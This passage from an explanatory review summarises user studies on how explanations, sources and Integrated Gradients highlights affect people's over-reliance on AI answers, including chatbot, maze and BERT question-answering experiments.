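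Recchia and colleagues got a similar result with 192 people who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Everyone could question a version of GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right for three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They shifted less towards the model's answer than the other half did, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. But the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 69 per cent without. Accepting the model's direct answers every time would have given 75 per cent.

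### Missing, inconsistent and checkable explanations

The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* comes closer to testing what happens when explanations are unsatisfying. Its 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. For each question, the chatbot gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but could not search the web themselves.

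| Chatbot's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants rated the justification for answers without explanations or sources below 3 out of 7, compared with about 5.5 for answers with explanations, and agreed with the unexplained answers less often. But leaving out the explanation reduced agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by only about 5, and people did not spend more time on the unexplained answers. They agreed with unexplained answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. In this case, an unsatisfying response made people more suspicious without making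 them better at spotting mistakes. However, they had nothing to check the answers against, whereas participants in the BERT experiment always had the passage.

Explanations that contradicted themselves had a more useful effect. One response said that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half of the continent's people in Brazil. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. The time they took did not differ significantly, so they seem to have noticed the problem without a long search.

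This finding comes from only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and the contradictions arose naturally, so those questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained contradictions, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. But a contradiction gives a reader a specific reason to doubt an answer, while a scattered IG map does not, because highlights contain no statements that could conflict.

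Sources were the only addition that both increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question with sources and 0.89 minutes without them. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong and gave sources, people who opened one were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. People chose whether to open the links, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they already were.

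### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If so, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier, which is nearly the opposite of what the scrutiny conjecture predicts.

Researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, in which a simulated AI suggested an exit from a maze and highlighted a path to it as the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could see the mistake by following it. In the first study, the highlights reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In later studies, explanations reduced over-reliance more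 when they took less effort to understand, and people over-relied less when they earned more for correct answers.

Unlike an IG map, the maze highlights show a complete proposed solution, which is certainly wrong if its path goes through a wall. An IG map shows which words received high scores, and no pattern of highlighted words proves that an answer is wrong.

The account still leaves room for the scrutiny conjecture when the text is short. Someone who can't use an explanation can either accept the answer or work it out alone. Working it out from a 150-word passage takes little effort, so a useless explanation might well lead people to read the passage. With a 50-page contract it would take hours, so people would be more likely to accept the answer. Even if IG highlights did make people check more carefully in the BERT experiment, the effect might disappear with the longer texts for which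 users most need help.

### Poor explanations also discredit right answers

A poor explanation can also make people reject a right answer. This happened in the chatbot experiment when explanations were missing, and in the fact-checking experiment when people saw arguments for both sides. The BERT experiment could hardly detect this effect, because people rejected only 29 of 544 right answers across all conditions.

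This is a particular concern for IG because people rated its highlights as significantly worse than human ones only when the answer was right. If poor highlights make people doubt an answer, then switching from human highlights to IG would add doubt mainly about right answers, whereas a useful warning would add doubt mainly about wrong ones.

Cognitive forcing and arguments for both sides, which prompt people deliberately, also reduced accuracy when the AI was right. But a designer can measure and adjust the effects of these prompts and use them selectively, for instance only when the model's confidence is low or a mistake would be serious, whereas nobody chooses which answers get a confusing IG map. A confusing map also takes time away from reading the passage, and people who see many such maps may learn to ignore them, which would end any benefit. Pafla and colleagues advise designers to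 encourage users to check answers thoroughly, whether or not the screen shows a map, and do not propose unhelpful highlights as a remedy.
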